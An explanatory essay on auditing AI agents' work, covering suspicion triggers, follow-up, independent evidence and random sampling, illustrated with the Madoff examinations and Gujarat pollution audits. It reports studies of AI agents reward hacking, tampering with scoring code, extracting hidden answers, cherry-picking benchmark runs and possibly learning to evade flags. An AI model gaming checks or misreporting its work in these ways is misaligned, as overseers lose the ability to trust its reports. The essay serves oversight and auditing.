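The main objection to these triggers is that they penalise excellence. Jacob and Levitt used large gains to choose suspect classrooms, so they warned that their false alarms would probably be concentrated among classrooms with large real gains. A company that slows down or replaces every flagged agent could lose its best ones. The teams that run the agents would also learn to avoid outstanding results. If a developer penalised flags in training, the agents might learn to add a few believable failures.

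Public suspicion does even more damage when the worker is a person. In July 2026, FIDE's ethics commission banned Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion, for two years, with the second year suspended. It found that he had made unjustified public accusations of cheating and exposed the players he accused to reputational and psychological harm. The commission did not decide whether his statistical method was sound, because he had not fully disclosed it. The Court of Arbitration for Sport is due to hear his appeal on 4 December, according to Championat's *Названа дата процедуры рассмотрения апелляции Крамника на решение ФИДЕ об отстранении*.

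FIDE's regulations guard against weak accusations by treating a complaint as unfounded if its only basis is that someone played better than their rating. An auditor of AI agents should not copy that rule, because an unexpectedly good result may be the only visible sign of a fault. A better safeguard is to make sure that a flag by itself does not penalize the agent. The agent keeps working unless a mistake could cause irreversible harm. The auditor pays for the audit, keeps the flag confidential and leaves it out of any ranking of agents or teams.

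An audit can also benefit a good worker. Jacob and Levitt pointed out that their method identified teachers who deserved rewards and whose teaching others could study. Similarly, an agent whose excellent results survive a deep audit gains a verified record, which the auditor can use to raise the agent's limits.

An audit can delay work and take up the time of the team that runs the agent, so the company should add those costs to the price of the audit. If they come to $200, a $500 audit costs $700, and at a 2% base rate the avoidable loss must exceed about $3,000, instead of $2,200, to justify the audit.

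## What to do once a trigger fires

A trigger is of little use if the follow-up can't establish whether the work was sound. The SEC received its first complaint pointing to Madoff in 1992, and by 2006 it had opened five examinations and investigations. None found the fraud, mainly because staff took Madoff's word that he was trading.

### How the SEC followed up on Madoff

*Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009) gave the Senate the findings of the SEC's inspector general, its internal watchdog. The SEC had received six substantive complaints about Madoff. The first concerned a company that promised "100%" safe investments, and the SEC learned that all of its customers' money went through Madoff. Markopolos sent the second, in three versions. In 2003 a hedge fund manager questioned whether Madoff was trading as many options as he claimed. In 2004 SEC staff found another firm's internal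 emails, including a step-by-step explanation of why he could not be trading that many. In October 2005 an investor who had withdrawn more than $5 million wrote anonymously. A "concerned citizen" sent the last complaint in December 2006 and wrote again in 2008 to say that Madoff kept two sets of records.

SEC staff knew who could confirm the trades. The Depository Trust Company (DTC) keeps records of the shares each firm holds, and the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), then the industry's own regulator, collected data on trades.

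| Inquiry | Outside evidence | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 examination | DTC records of Madoff's shares | Examiners got the records from Madoff, not from the DTC |
| 2004 examination | NASD trading data | Examiners drafted a letter but never sent it, saying the data would take too long to review |
| 2005 examination | Records from Barclays, which Madoff said cleared trades in London | Barclays reported no recent trades and named a UK affiliate that dealt with Madoff, but nobody contacted the affiliate |
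| 2006 investigation | NASD data on Madoff's options on one date | NASD reported that he had none, and investigators took no further steps |
| 2006 investigation | Confirmation from European trading partners | Investigators drafted a letter but decided not to send it |

In May 2006 Madoff gave investigators his DTC account number. He later said he had thought it was "game over" and was astonished that the SEC did not follow up, according to Insurance Journal (2009).

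The inspector general's consultants eventually compared Madoff's trade confirmations with his DTC account. The confirmations for Fairfield Sentry showed 35,682,300 shares in 14 companies on 26 January 2005, but the account held only 90,200, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009). This alone would not have proved a Ponzi scheme, since Madoff could have said he traded in Europe, but the consultants concluded that further questions would probably have exposed him. Although they had hindsight, the 2004 and 2005 examiners had specific complaints about his trading and could have asked for the same records.

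Both of those examinations concentrated on front-running. The 2004 team's group specialised in it, although the complaint raised other problems, including whether Madoff was carrying out his strategy at all. A manager discussed these problems with the hedge fund manager by phone, but nobody changed the plan. The SEC moved the team to other work before it had finished, and it never resumed the examination. The 2005 team decided that Madoff was not front-running and closed its examination. Its supervisor later said, "we never found [out] why he was making those returns".

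The SEC's examinations ruled out one explanation for Madoff's returns without establishing what produced them, yet they made him look safer. He told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him, and Kotz found that this encouraged more people to invest.

### Preserve the evidence and hold the work

When a trigger fires, the organisation should first copy everything related to the flagged work to a place where the agent cannot change it. That includes the outputs, logs, instructions, model version, grader and source data. For the shop agent, it also includes the shops' websites as they are that day. If a shop changes its hours before the auditor looks, the auditor won't be able to tell from a mismatch whether the agent was wrong.

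Some evidence will be missing unless the organisation was already keeping it. Within two days of receiving the assignment, Kotz's office told the whole SEC to preserve its Madoff records, but failed backups and lost, mislabelled or corrupted tapes had still left large gaps in the emails. An organisation that tests for low variance over 20 weekly batches needs to keep its logs for longer than 20 weeks, or the oldest evidence will be gone when the trigger fires.

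Next, the organisation pauses any use of the work that it cannot undo, such as a payment, a deletion or a print run. Other uses can continue if people know that the work is unverified. The company could leave the opening hours that the shop agent reported on its website with a warning, but it should not send out the leaflets. It also needs to find out which colleagues and other agents are already using the hours.

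Holding work is disruptive, so each hold needs an owner and a deadline. The SEC Office of Inspector General recommended that staff notify the SEC's chairman of any examination still open after 180 days. A deadline of a few days may suit an agent's weekly work better.

### Count flagged results in more than one way

The organisation may need a success rate before the audit is finished. METR (2026), which tests AI models, had a similar problem when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often with this model than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

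| How METR counted cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | – |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Counting cheating attempts as failures can underestimate a model's ability, because the model might also have been able to do the task honestly, while counting them as successes can overestimate it. Excluding them left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. METR therefore also considered the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

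A company can make the same three calculations. Suppose an agent reports 44 successes on 50 tasks, and 10 of the successes are suspect. Its success rate is 68% if those 10 count as failures, 85% if they are left out and 88% if they count as successes. A company that needs a rate of 60% can keep using the agent during the audit, because all three rates exceed that. A company that needs 80% has to wait until the audit resolves the 10 suspect tasks. The true rate could be below 68% if any of the other 34 successes are also unsound.

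### Choose the auditor and write down the questions

The auditor should not be someone who built the agent or whose bonus depends on it. A second agent based on the same model is also a poor choice because it may make the same mistakes. It can help search the logs, but a person should confirm what it finds.

The auditor also needs the right skills. SEC managers acknowledged that their investment-adviser specialists would have known to verify Madoff's returns and check who held the assets, but the examination teams never consulted them. For the shop agent, someone who can read web server logs may be more useful than an expert on shops.

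Before starting, the auditor lists every plausible explanation and the evidence that would confirm it or rule it out. Similarly, the SEC Office of Inspector General recommended that examiners following up on complaints write a plan that covers every concern, update it as new facts emerge, and finish with a report that gives a finding on each concern. Under that rule, the 2005 team could not have closed its examination just by ruling out front-running.

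### Test the cheap explanations first

The auditor starts with explanations that are quick to test and do not involve gaming or fabrication. An explanation closes the flag only if it accounts for the whole anomaly. To check this, the auditor corrects the results for the proposed cause and applies the trigger again.

The form-reading agent, for example, reports 99% on a batch of 1,000 forms although its ceiling is 96%. The auditor first checks for a **faulty measure** by giving the grader some answers known to be wrong. If the grader accepts blank answers as correct, the auditor fixes it and regrades the batch. If the score then falls to 94%, the auditor closes the flag, although the company now has to accept the lower score. If it stays at 99%, the auditor looks for another cause.

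The next possibility is **leaked answers**. The auditor checks the logs to see whether the agent opened the answer key, then gives it new forms whose answers it could not have seen. If the agent scores 94% on forms of similar difficulty, the leak probably explains the flag. The company should replace the original score with the new one.

Blocking access to the answers can also reveal a leak. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes how the company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked a website that hosted many of the benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%. However, blocking a website might also remove useful reference material, so a drop in performance is weaker evidence of a leak than a log showing that the agent opened the answers.

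The agent may not have known that the answers were off limits, but NIST points out that this does not affect whether the score is valid. Validity depends on whether the agent solved the task as the evaluator intended.

To check for easy tasks, the auditor counts the illegible forms in the batch. If there are only 10, the ceiling that week was 99% and the auditor closes the flag. If the results were too even, the auditor recalculates the expected variance from the actual mix of tasks and repeats the dispersion test.

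The auditor checks for **selection** by comparing the report with the full list of assigned tasks and attempts. Suppose the agent received 1,000 forms, returned 40 as unreadable, and got 950 of the rest right. Its accuracy is 99% on the 960 forms it reported on, but 95% on all 1,000. The corrected figure is below the ceiling, so the auditor closes the flag.

Selection can also affect repeated measurements of one piece of work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a case where a user asked the model to make a program faster. After finishing the improvements, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, in search of a lucky measurement. Its notes gave a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds, but it recorded a run of 7.473 as "NEW BEST". The median is the better estimate of the program's speed.

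An agent's explanation of why its results are so good is only another claim to test, though asking for one is quicker than checking the results. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user asked Mythos Preview whether a piece of code was necessary, and the model confidently gave two contradictory explanations. The user then settled the question with a single request to run a test. The SEC's examiners relied too much on Madoff's explanations. He told them that he had no advisory clients, then four, then "closer to 15", and they still accepted his account of how he executed his trades.

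### Then look for gaming and fabrication

If the explanations that are quick to check don't account for the results, the auditor checks whether the work does what the company needed. For the repair agent, that means recreating the original fault and seeing whether the program still fails. If the repairs work under tests the agent has not seen, the auditor closes the flag. If they don't, the auditor has found reward hacking, and the company has to redo the repairs and correct the tests that wrongly passed them.

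Anthropic found two new forms of reward hacking when it tested Mythos Preview on research tasks. In one task, the model moved calculations into code that the timer did not cover. In the other, it found the data that the grader would use and trained its forecasting model on them. Anthropic excluded every trial that its checks flagged, and people reviewed all the highest-scoring trials. These steps protect the highest reported score, but an auditor should also review some ordinary results.

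The auditor checks for fabrication last because it usually takes the most work to rule out. This check has to be independent, since an agent that invents results can also invent the records that support them. Insurance Journal quoted a senior SEC examiner as saying of anyone running a Ponzi scheme that "they're not going to hesitate to lie to create records". For the shop agent, the auditor would compare the reported visits with the company's network records and the reported hours with those on the shops' websites.

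A false report can come from misreading a real record rather than from fabrication. In one of Anthropic's examples, Mythos Preview reported that a training run had reached 100% of its target because it had misread the target as the amount completed. It corrected itself when the user questioned it. Clearer labels on the record might prevent this mistake.

An auditor can close the flag after finding no invented entries in a large enough random sample. If 5% of the shop agent's entries were invented, an auditor who recognises every invented entry would find at least one in a random sample of 60 about 19 times in 20. An auditor who recognises only 80% of them would need to check about 75 entries for the same assurance. A company that cannot tolerate even 1% of entries being invented needs a sample of about 300, assuming perfect recognition.

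If the work passes all these checks, the agent is probably as good as it seemed. If the auditor cannot get the necessary evidence, the flag should stay open and the company should keep any irreversible uses on hold.

### When the work is real but smaller than claimed

An audit can also find that the work is sound but less impressive than people thought. In the first weeks after Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally, there were several claims that the model had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real, but "smaller or differently shaped than initially understood". In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In others, it was less clear who deserved the credit after Anthropic reviewed the whole timeline.

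Anthropic acknowledged some selection bias because it had concentrated on positive claims. This kind of review would also miss contributions that nobody had noticed. Anthropic used the finding to support its conclusion that AI had not caused its recent faster progress, and outsiders cannot check the individual claims because the passage does not identify them. The review is still a useful example for auditors, who should check that a result is correct and also find out what people gave the agent and which steps it chose itself.

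### Widen the audit

If the auditor finds a fault, the same cause may have affected other work, and how far to look depends on that cause. A faulty grader puts every result it scored in doubt, whichever agent did the work. If the agent gamed its tests, the auditor should check other tasks done by the same model version, starting with those that offered a similar shortcut. Earlier versions may also have gamed their tests.

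In its first inquiry, in 1992, the SEC suspected one of Madoff's associates of running a Ponzi scheme and made sure that the associate's customers got their money back. But it failed to widen the inquiry to Madoff, who had made all the investment decisions. Kotz found that the SEC seemed not to have considered that Madoff could have repaid those customers with other clients' money.

Checking a few other tasks may not be enough. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) warns that spot checks can miss behaviour as infrequent as cheating. It built an AI tool to search the logs of its past agent evaluations, and the tool found cases where agents had obtained the answers or exploited the grader. People confirmed each case of successful cheating that CAISI reported. The number of cases found on each benchmark can't be used to tell which one agents cheat on most, because the logs came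 from different sets of models and different numbers of runs.

### Record every flag, including false alarms

The company should keep one register of flags that all its auditors can see. In 2005 two SEC offices were examining Madoff at the same time without knowing it, and one of them learned of the overlap from Madoff. The register should record why each trigger fired, what the auditor checked, what the audit cost and how it ended.

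Those records show whether the threshold is still worth using. The company with 1,000 work streams expected to audit about 41 flagged streams and find faults in about 10 of them. If it finds faults in only four, each fault costs about $5,100 to find instead of $2,200. The company may then need a stricter trigger, or it may have fewer faulty streams than it thought.

A flag should count as a false alarm only once the auditor has resolved it. If the SEC had counted the 2005 examination as a false alarm because the team found no front-running, its records would have made complaints about Madoff seem less reliable. The company should count unresolved flags separately and note what new evidence would reopen a case. The SEC Office of Inspector General found that the SEC's New York office took one day to decide against investigating Markopolos's 2001 submission and did not reconsider after two articles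 questioned Madoff's returns that May.

### Why flags should not become training targets

A developer may want to use flags to train the next version of a model, for example by penalising any work that a trigger flags. This rewards any change that leads to fewer flags, whether the model learns to do the work properly or learns to produce faulty work that the trigger does not detect.

METR raised a similar concern when it discussed GPT-5.6 Sol, saying it could become more worried if future models show far fewer visible faults, because they may have learned to evade detection. It found it reassuring that Sol's cheating was fairly easy to see, since this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. It also approved of OpenAI's decision not to train Sol against its chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes out as it works, because such training could put pressure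 on it to hide its intentions. The concern about future models is METR's judgement, not an experimental result, and a model with fewer visible faults may simply be better.

A company can keep some checks out of training to help tell whether an agent's work has improved or the agent has learned to avoid being flagged. Suppose a trigger flagged 6% of an agent's batches before an update and 1% afterwards. If random audits kept out of training find faults in 2% of batches both before and after, the agent has probably learned to avoid the flags. If the audits find fewer faults too, the improvement is more likely to be real, provided the auditors can still recognise the faults. METR argued that ordinary pre-release tests cannot settle the question and that evaluators need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

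A company that does not train models can create the same pressure by accident. If it tries ten versions of an agent's instructions and keeps the one with the fewest flags, it may choose the version whose faults are hardest to see. Telling the agent the threshold can have a similar effect. Correcting whatever caused the flag is safer. CAISI suggests closing loopholes in tasks and stating the rules clearly in the agent's instructions. For the repair agent, that means adding tests that fail unless the fault is gone, and telling the agent to report any repair it cannot make.

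## Checking against evidence the agent did not produce

SEC examiners got Madoff's share records from Madoff himself. An auditor makes the same mistake by checking an AI agent's work against a log or a test that the agent could have changed. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) call an agent's success verifiable only if someone can check it "by evidence outside the model's own narrative". The public evidence they reviewed gave stronger support to the claim that agents can now act in more ways than to the claim that anyone can verify what the agents did.

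### Five questions about the evidence

To judge how independent a check is, the auditor asks:

1. Who produced the evidence?
2. Who has held it since?
3. Did the agent know in advance what the auditor would check?
4. Who gains from the answer?
5. Does the checker make the same mistakes as the agent?

Evidence that the agent neither produced nor could alter can still mislead. If the shop agent knows that the auditor only phones shops in one city, careful work there doesn't show that it was careful elsewhere. If the team that runs the agent makes the calls, it has a reason not to check thoroughly. If the checker is a second AI agent that relies on the same outdated web page, the two will agree on the wrong hours.

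The table applies the questions to three kinds of evidence about the shop agent's work.

| Question | Agent's list of visits | Company's network records | Phone calls to a sample of shops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who produced it? | The agent | The company's network equipment | Shop staff |
| Who holds it? | The agent, in a folder it can edit | The IT department | The auditor |
| Did the agent know in advance? | Yes | Possibly | No, if the auditor picks the shops afterwards |
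| Who gains from the answer? | The team that runs the agent | Nobody in the IT department | Nobody, if the caller's pay is fixed |
| Same mistakes as the agent? | Yes | No | Rarely |

The network records take little effort to check and are hard to fake, but they show only that the agent opened a page, not that it copied the hours correctly. The phone calls take more effort, but they check more directly whether the hours are right.

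### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The question of who gains can matter more than the others, as an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat showed. Since 1996, Gujarat has required yearly environmental audits of factories with high pollution potential. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of a different arrangement, run with the state regulator. The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, and about half of them, chosen at random, stayed under the old scheme.

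To check the accuracy of the old audits, the researchers sent engineering colleges on unannounced visits, called back-checks, to measure the same pollutants at the same places. The table compares the two sets of readings for particulates (fine solid matter in the air) at plants under the old scheme.

| Reading compared with the legal limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Below 75% of the limit | 20% | 22% |
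| From 75% to 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |
| Over the limit | 7% | 59% |

The cluster just under the limit is the kind of pattern that should trigger an audit. The back-checks didn't cluster there, which ruled out two innocent explanations. If plants had cleaned up only as much as the law required, or if the regulator had set the limit at a level most plants could just meet, the back-checks would have clustered there too. The auditors also missed some very clean plants, probably because reporting a figure just under the limit cost less than measuring. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost an estimated 40,000.

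Under the new arrangement, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and a central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees. The colleges back-checked a random 20% of the readings. The auditors knew the percentage but not which readings would be checked. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

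False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from hiring more honest firms. The plants also polluted 28% less, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, a research network the researchers belong to.

The new arrangement did not end false reporting. Auditors still put 39% of particulate readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks. It is also unclear how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new arrangement got all of them. Reported pollution at those plants jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had an effect of its own, but no comparison group had the other changes without it. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one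 another. For example, back-checks would be less effective if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired.

The regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking in January 2015, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study. J-PAL reports that software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor the regulator can choose who audits which plant. It also reports that many plants have since installed instruments that send live emissions readings.

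The people who select an AI checker may need to please a client, even though the checker itself doesn't. If the team that runs the shop agent can try several checkers and keep one, it may keep the most lenient without meaning to. A company can avoid this by having a separate office choose and pay for the checker, and by rechecking a random sample of the work that the checker passes.

### What each kind of check costs and shows

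The cheapest checks rerun the agent's work, and the most expensive gather new facts about the world.

| Check | Cost | What a good result shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning in a clean environment | Computing time | The result does not depend on files or settings that the agent left behind | A wrong method, which gives the same wrong result again |
| Recomputing on held-out data | Computing time, plus data that someone has kept from the agent | The result holds on cases the agent has not seen | Flaws that the held-out data share with the original data |
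| Third-party confirmation | Little work, but days of waiting | Someone else's records agree | A third party that gains from the error or copied the agent's figures |
| Redoing a sample by hand | Skilled time for every item | The sampled items are right | Rare faults outside the sample |
| Physical measurement | Visits and equipment | The thing exists and was in the stated condition that day | Changes before or after the visit |
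| Waiting for real outcomes | Little money, but weeks or years | Whether the work achieved its purpose | Luck, and any damage done in the meantime |

The auditor should choose the check that would give a different answer if the suspected fault were real, which is not always the one that uses more resources. If a sales agent counts returned goods as sales, a clean rerun would give the same total, but ten minutes with the returns ledger would expose the mistake.

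**Code** suits automatic checks because it is easy to run again. The company runs the agent's program on a clean machine with its own copy of the tests. It also tries the program on inputs the agent has not seen, as Budanaz and colleagues did to expose stored results.

Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, tested how much difference an outside copy of the scoring program makes. Their agents improved programs that train small AI models, and could edit the program that scored the results. The agents proposed changes to the scoring program in about half of the runs, though nobody asked them to tamper with it. When the researchers scored the work with an untouched copy, those changes had no effect on the score. This protection lengthened the typical run by 25–31%.

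An untouched scoring program still gives a false score if the agent has trained on the test data. In runs that the researchers scripted to cheat, protecting only the scoring program never prevented this, and they had to block access to the test data as well. The study used only two small models, so the rate of tampering may be very different for the agents companies use now.

Reported and recomputed scores can also differ when the agent is honest. In control runs where the agent changed nothing, they differed in 7 of 120 runs with one model and 4 of 120 with the other. An auditor who treated every mismatch as cheating would have raised false alarms in 3–6% of those runs. Atinafu and Cohen classed a mismatch as inconclusive unless they had other evidence of tampering.

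**Bookkeeping** has good outside evidence because other people record the same transactions. To check the invoice agent, the auditor gets statements directly from the bank and asks suppliers what they are owed, using contact details that did not come from the agent. Suppliers are more likely to report underpayments than overpayments, so their replies are less reliable for finding overpayments. An ordinary program can match each invoice to a purchase order and a delivery record. If the accounts list 1,200 boxes in the warehouse, someone can count the boxes to check that figure.

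### Research, where the agent also writes the evidence

Research is harder to check, because an agent may choose the data, run the experiment, measure the result and write the report. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 38 tasks to agents built on 17 models. Twenty were research-pipeline tasks, such as analysing an experiment or reporting how accurate a model is. The other 18 were task-specific and asked for a working product, such as a faster program. The instructions set a pass mark but did not suggest cheating.

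The agents reward-hacked in 30.5% of runs on the research-pipeline tasks and 2.9% on the task-specific ones. The kind of task explained much more of the variation than the choice of model. The researchers deliberately gave the tasks scoring rules with weaknesses, so these rates are not estimates for ordinary research. The tenfold gap is more informative than either rate, and it suggests prioritizing independent checks on work where the agent also produces the evidence.

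In a separate setting, Huang and colleagues allowed the agents to game the scoring, which produced 505 confirmed hacks. A panel of three language models, which saw only the submitted code and the reported score, missed 33 of them (6.5%), while checks that reran the work on held-out data missed 38 (7.5%).

Both figures may be too low because language models also supplied the reference labels. A second panel decided which submissions counted as hacks, using the code, the agent's account of its work and the results of the held-out rerun. A hack that both panels overlooked would not be among the 505. Hacks that the rerun failed to expose may also be missing, since they were harder for the second panel to recognise.

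The reviewing panel flagged none of 102 honest submissions, but a sample that small is consistent with a false alarm rate of up to 3.6%. At that rate, most flags would be wrong where faulty work is rare.

Giving reviewers more of the agent's own record helped only partly. Three of the 33 missed cases turned out to be disputed, and nine of the other 30 still passed when reviewers read the full record of the agent's work. The record showed what the agent had done, but reviewers still had to decide whether the agent's method supported its claim.

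In another setting, the agents had to try to get past the reviewers, and 56 hacks succeeded. A new panel of three different models passed 79% of those hacks, while the held-out rerun passed only 9%. The labels favour the rerun here too, though probably not enough to explain the gap. Giving a checker new evidence seems to matter more than changing the checker.

For research, the auditor should withhold some data from the agent and test the claim itself, not just whether the reported number can be reproduced. If an agent claims that a new method beats an old one, rerunning the experiment will reproduce the reported gap even if the agent set up the old method badly. Someone who knows the field should set up the old method properly and repeat the comparison.

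### AI judges that make the same mistakes

Companies often ask several AI models to judge a piece of work and accept the majority verdict. Kohli tested a panel of nine models from seven developers in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted the most common answer among 100 people as correct.

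The judges tended to be wrong about the same pairs. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of r, the panel is worth

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges. The bottom of the fraction is the same factor that raises the variance of a batch when tasks share errors. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2. Adding judges with the same correlation could never bring the panel above about 2.6.

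When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02%. The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%.

Using models from different developers hardly helped. Errors had a correlation of about 0.44 between two models from the same developer, and 0.39 between models from different ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for another panel, in which ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models also shared errors with a different kind of AI judge.

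Even on pairs where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges, so ambiguous sentences might explain only part of the problem. Panels of ten people were equivalent to an estimated 4.0 to 5.8, but this may be too high because people's answers also defined what was right. All the tasks involved choosing between fixed answers, so judges of reports or software may share more or fewer errors.

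An auditor needs to know how often the checker shares the agent's mistakes. Suppose an agent and an AI checker are each wrong on 10% of tasks. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1%, so the checker catches nine in ten of the agent's mistakes. If the errors have a correlation of 0.39, both are wrong on

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.39 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 4.5%

of tasks, and the checker catches only 55% of the mistakes. It is right just as often as before, so its overall accuracy gives no warning.

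*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this effect when models judged other models' answers. The judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given. Some also markedly overstated the accuracy of models from their own developer. The paper recommends testing each pairing of judge and model on questions with known answers. A company can run this test on the agent's audited past work by counting how many of the known mistakes the checker finds.

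### Grading the independence of an audit

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading an auditor's independence from 0 to 3 on each of three scales, instead of the usual yes-or-no classification.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | What do the auditor and agent share? | Who could falsify the evidence unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | The same model, tools and hosting | The agent |
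| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | The operator or the AI provider, but not the agent |
| 2 | An outside firm that the audited organisation hires and pays | At most a cloud service | The provider, but only before it commits the record |
| 3 | A regulator, insurer or other third party | No AI components, and separate access to the data | Only someone who breaks into the secure hardware |

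The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three, because someone who wants an undeserved pass needs to exploit only one weakness. If a supplier won't disclose which components its product uses, the second grade cannot be higher than 1.

Ghanem and Al-Bander give the example of an agent that handles a company's purchasing. An internal audit team checks it with a second agent built on the same family of models, using logs from the AI provider. The grades are 1, 0 and 1, so the overall grade is 0. The researchers calculate that this audit would find 5.9% of the faults the agent missed in two of four categories and none in the other two. They did not measure any real audit, and these figures depend on values they chose, including the assumption that the first agent also missed 90% of the faults the second one misses.

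Taking the lowest grade shows a company what to fix first. In the purchasing example, having a person or an ordinary matching program redo the most important checks would help more than enlarging the audit team. But the rule hides real differences, since the purchasing audit gets the same 0 as an agent that reviews itself and would find nothing.

A more serious objection comes from Gujarat, where plants hired and paid their own outside auditors under the old scheme. That arrangement scores a 2 for who controls the auditor. Ghanem and Al-Bander provisionally suggest 2 as the minimum for high-risk AI systems, and they assume in their calculations that such an auditor reports 90% of the faults it finds. In Gujarat, the auditors reported that 7% of particulate readings were over the limit, when the true share was about 59%. A company should aim for a 3 wherever the auditor has much to gain from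 a lenient report.

The grades also don't measure how much the evidence covers. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that recorded the contents of 3,413 web addresses and had to exclude 82 because the records might have been incomplete. In 74 of those cases, the software had stopped at exactly its size limit. Nobody had tampered with the records, but they might have covered only the beginning of each page. Under the proposal, every important record should therefore state whether it is complete, what it was drawn from and what it leaves out. For the shop agent, network records from one office connection would be incomplete if the agent could also use another connection.

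None of the three scales measures whether the agent knew about the check in advance, so the auditor has to consider that separately. The auditor can follow Gujarat's practice of announcing how often back-checks happen but not where.

### Work with no known answer yet

Some of an agent's work has nothing to check it against, such as a forecast of next year's sales, a recommended site for a warehouse or a proposal for a research project. The company can eventually compare the forecast with actual sales, but it may have to act before then.

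The auditor can still look for contradictions. If the agent gives a 30% chance that a rival will open a store by June and a 20% chance that it will open one by December, at least one figure is wrong. The auditor can also check the facts behind a recommendation, such as the rent and the number of lorries a site can take. Failing these checks shows that a plan is unreliable, but a bad plan can still pass them.

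Disagreement between checkers is informative for the same reason. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) uses logic to work out which accuracy levels are possible given the judges' answers, without knowing the right answers or assuming that the judges' errors are independent. Suppose two AI judges each decide whether 100 forecasts have adequate support, and they disagree on 30. One of them must be wrong each time, so they have made at least 30 mistakes between them and cannot both be more than 85% accurate. If the company needs 90% from each, at least one judge is not good enough. If they had agreed on all 100, both could still have been wrong every time.

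Short-term forecasts give earlier evidence. If an agent gives each of 50 unrelated events an 80% chance, about 40 should happen. If the agent's probabilities were right, 30 or fewer would happen only about once in 1,000 such sets of forecasts. All 50 would happen about once in 70,000 sets, so a perfect record is also a reason to investigate. The agent may have been far too cautious, or it may have learned some of the outcomes before it made the forecasts. Five forecasts are too few for this test, because all five events would happen about a third of the time.

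Past events are a poor test of an agent's forecasts because the model may have read about the outcomes in training. The company should store each new forecast, with its date, where the agent cannot change it, and score it when the outcome is known. It should also give forecasts that depend on the same cause less weight than independent ones, since one recession could make dozens of sales forecasts wrong at once.

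An agent that makes good short-term forecasts may still be wrong about the next five years. Until longer-term results come in, a company can limit how much it stakes on the agent's long-term forecasts. If the agent's plan calls for a five-year warehouse lease, the company could take a one-year lease and compare the first year's forecasts with actual sales before renewing.

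## Auditing at random as well as on suspicion

Independent evidence helps only with work that someone decides to check. A company that audits only flagged work never finds the faulty work that looks ordinary, so it can't tell whether its triggers miss a tenth of the faults or nine-tenths. So it also needs random audits, which are deep audits of work chosen by chance.

Random audits find some of the faults that triggers miss, and they let the company estimate how common faults are and what share of them the triggers catch. If whoever does the work responds to incentives, the chance of an audit may also deter faulty work.

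### How many audits it takes to find a fault

Suppose a share p of all tasks are faulty, and an audit of a faulty task finds the fault with probability d. One random audit then finds a fault with probability pd, and n audits all find nothing with probability (1 − pd)^n. For a 95% chance of finding at least one fault, that figure must be 5% or less, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − pd).

If 1% of tasks are faulty and audits are perfect, the company needs 299 audits (2.9957 ÷ 0.01005 = 298.1, rounded up). If each audit has only an 80% chance of catching a fault, the company needs 373.

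| Share of tasks that are faulty | Perfect audits needed | Audits needed if each finds 80% of faults |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 74 |
| 2% | 149 | 186 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 |

A good approximation is 3 ÷ pd when the audited tasks are a small part of the total. If there are only 1,000 tasks and 10 are faulty, 258 perfect audits are enough. If there are 100 tasks and one is faulty, the company has to audit 95 of them, so sampling saves little work on a small job.

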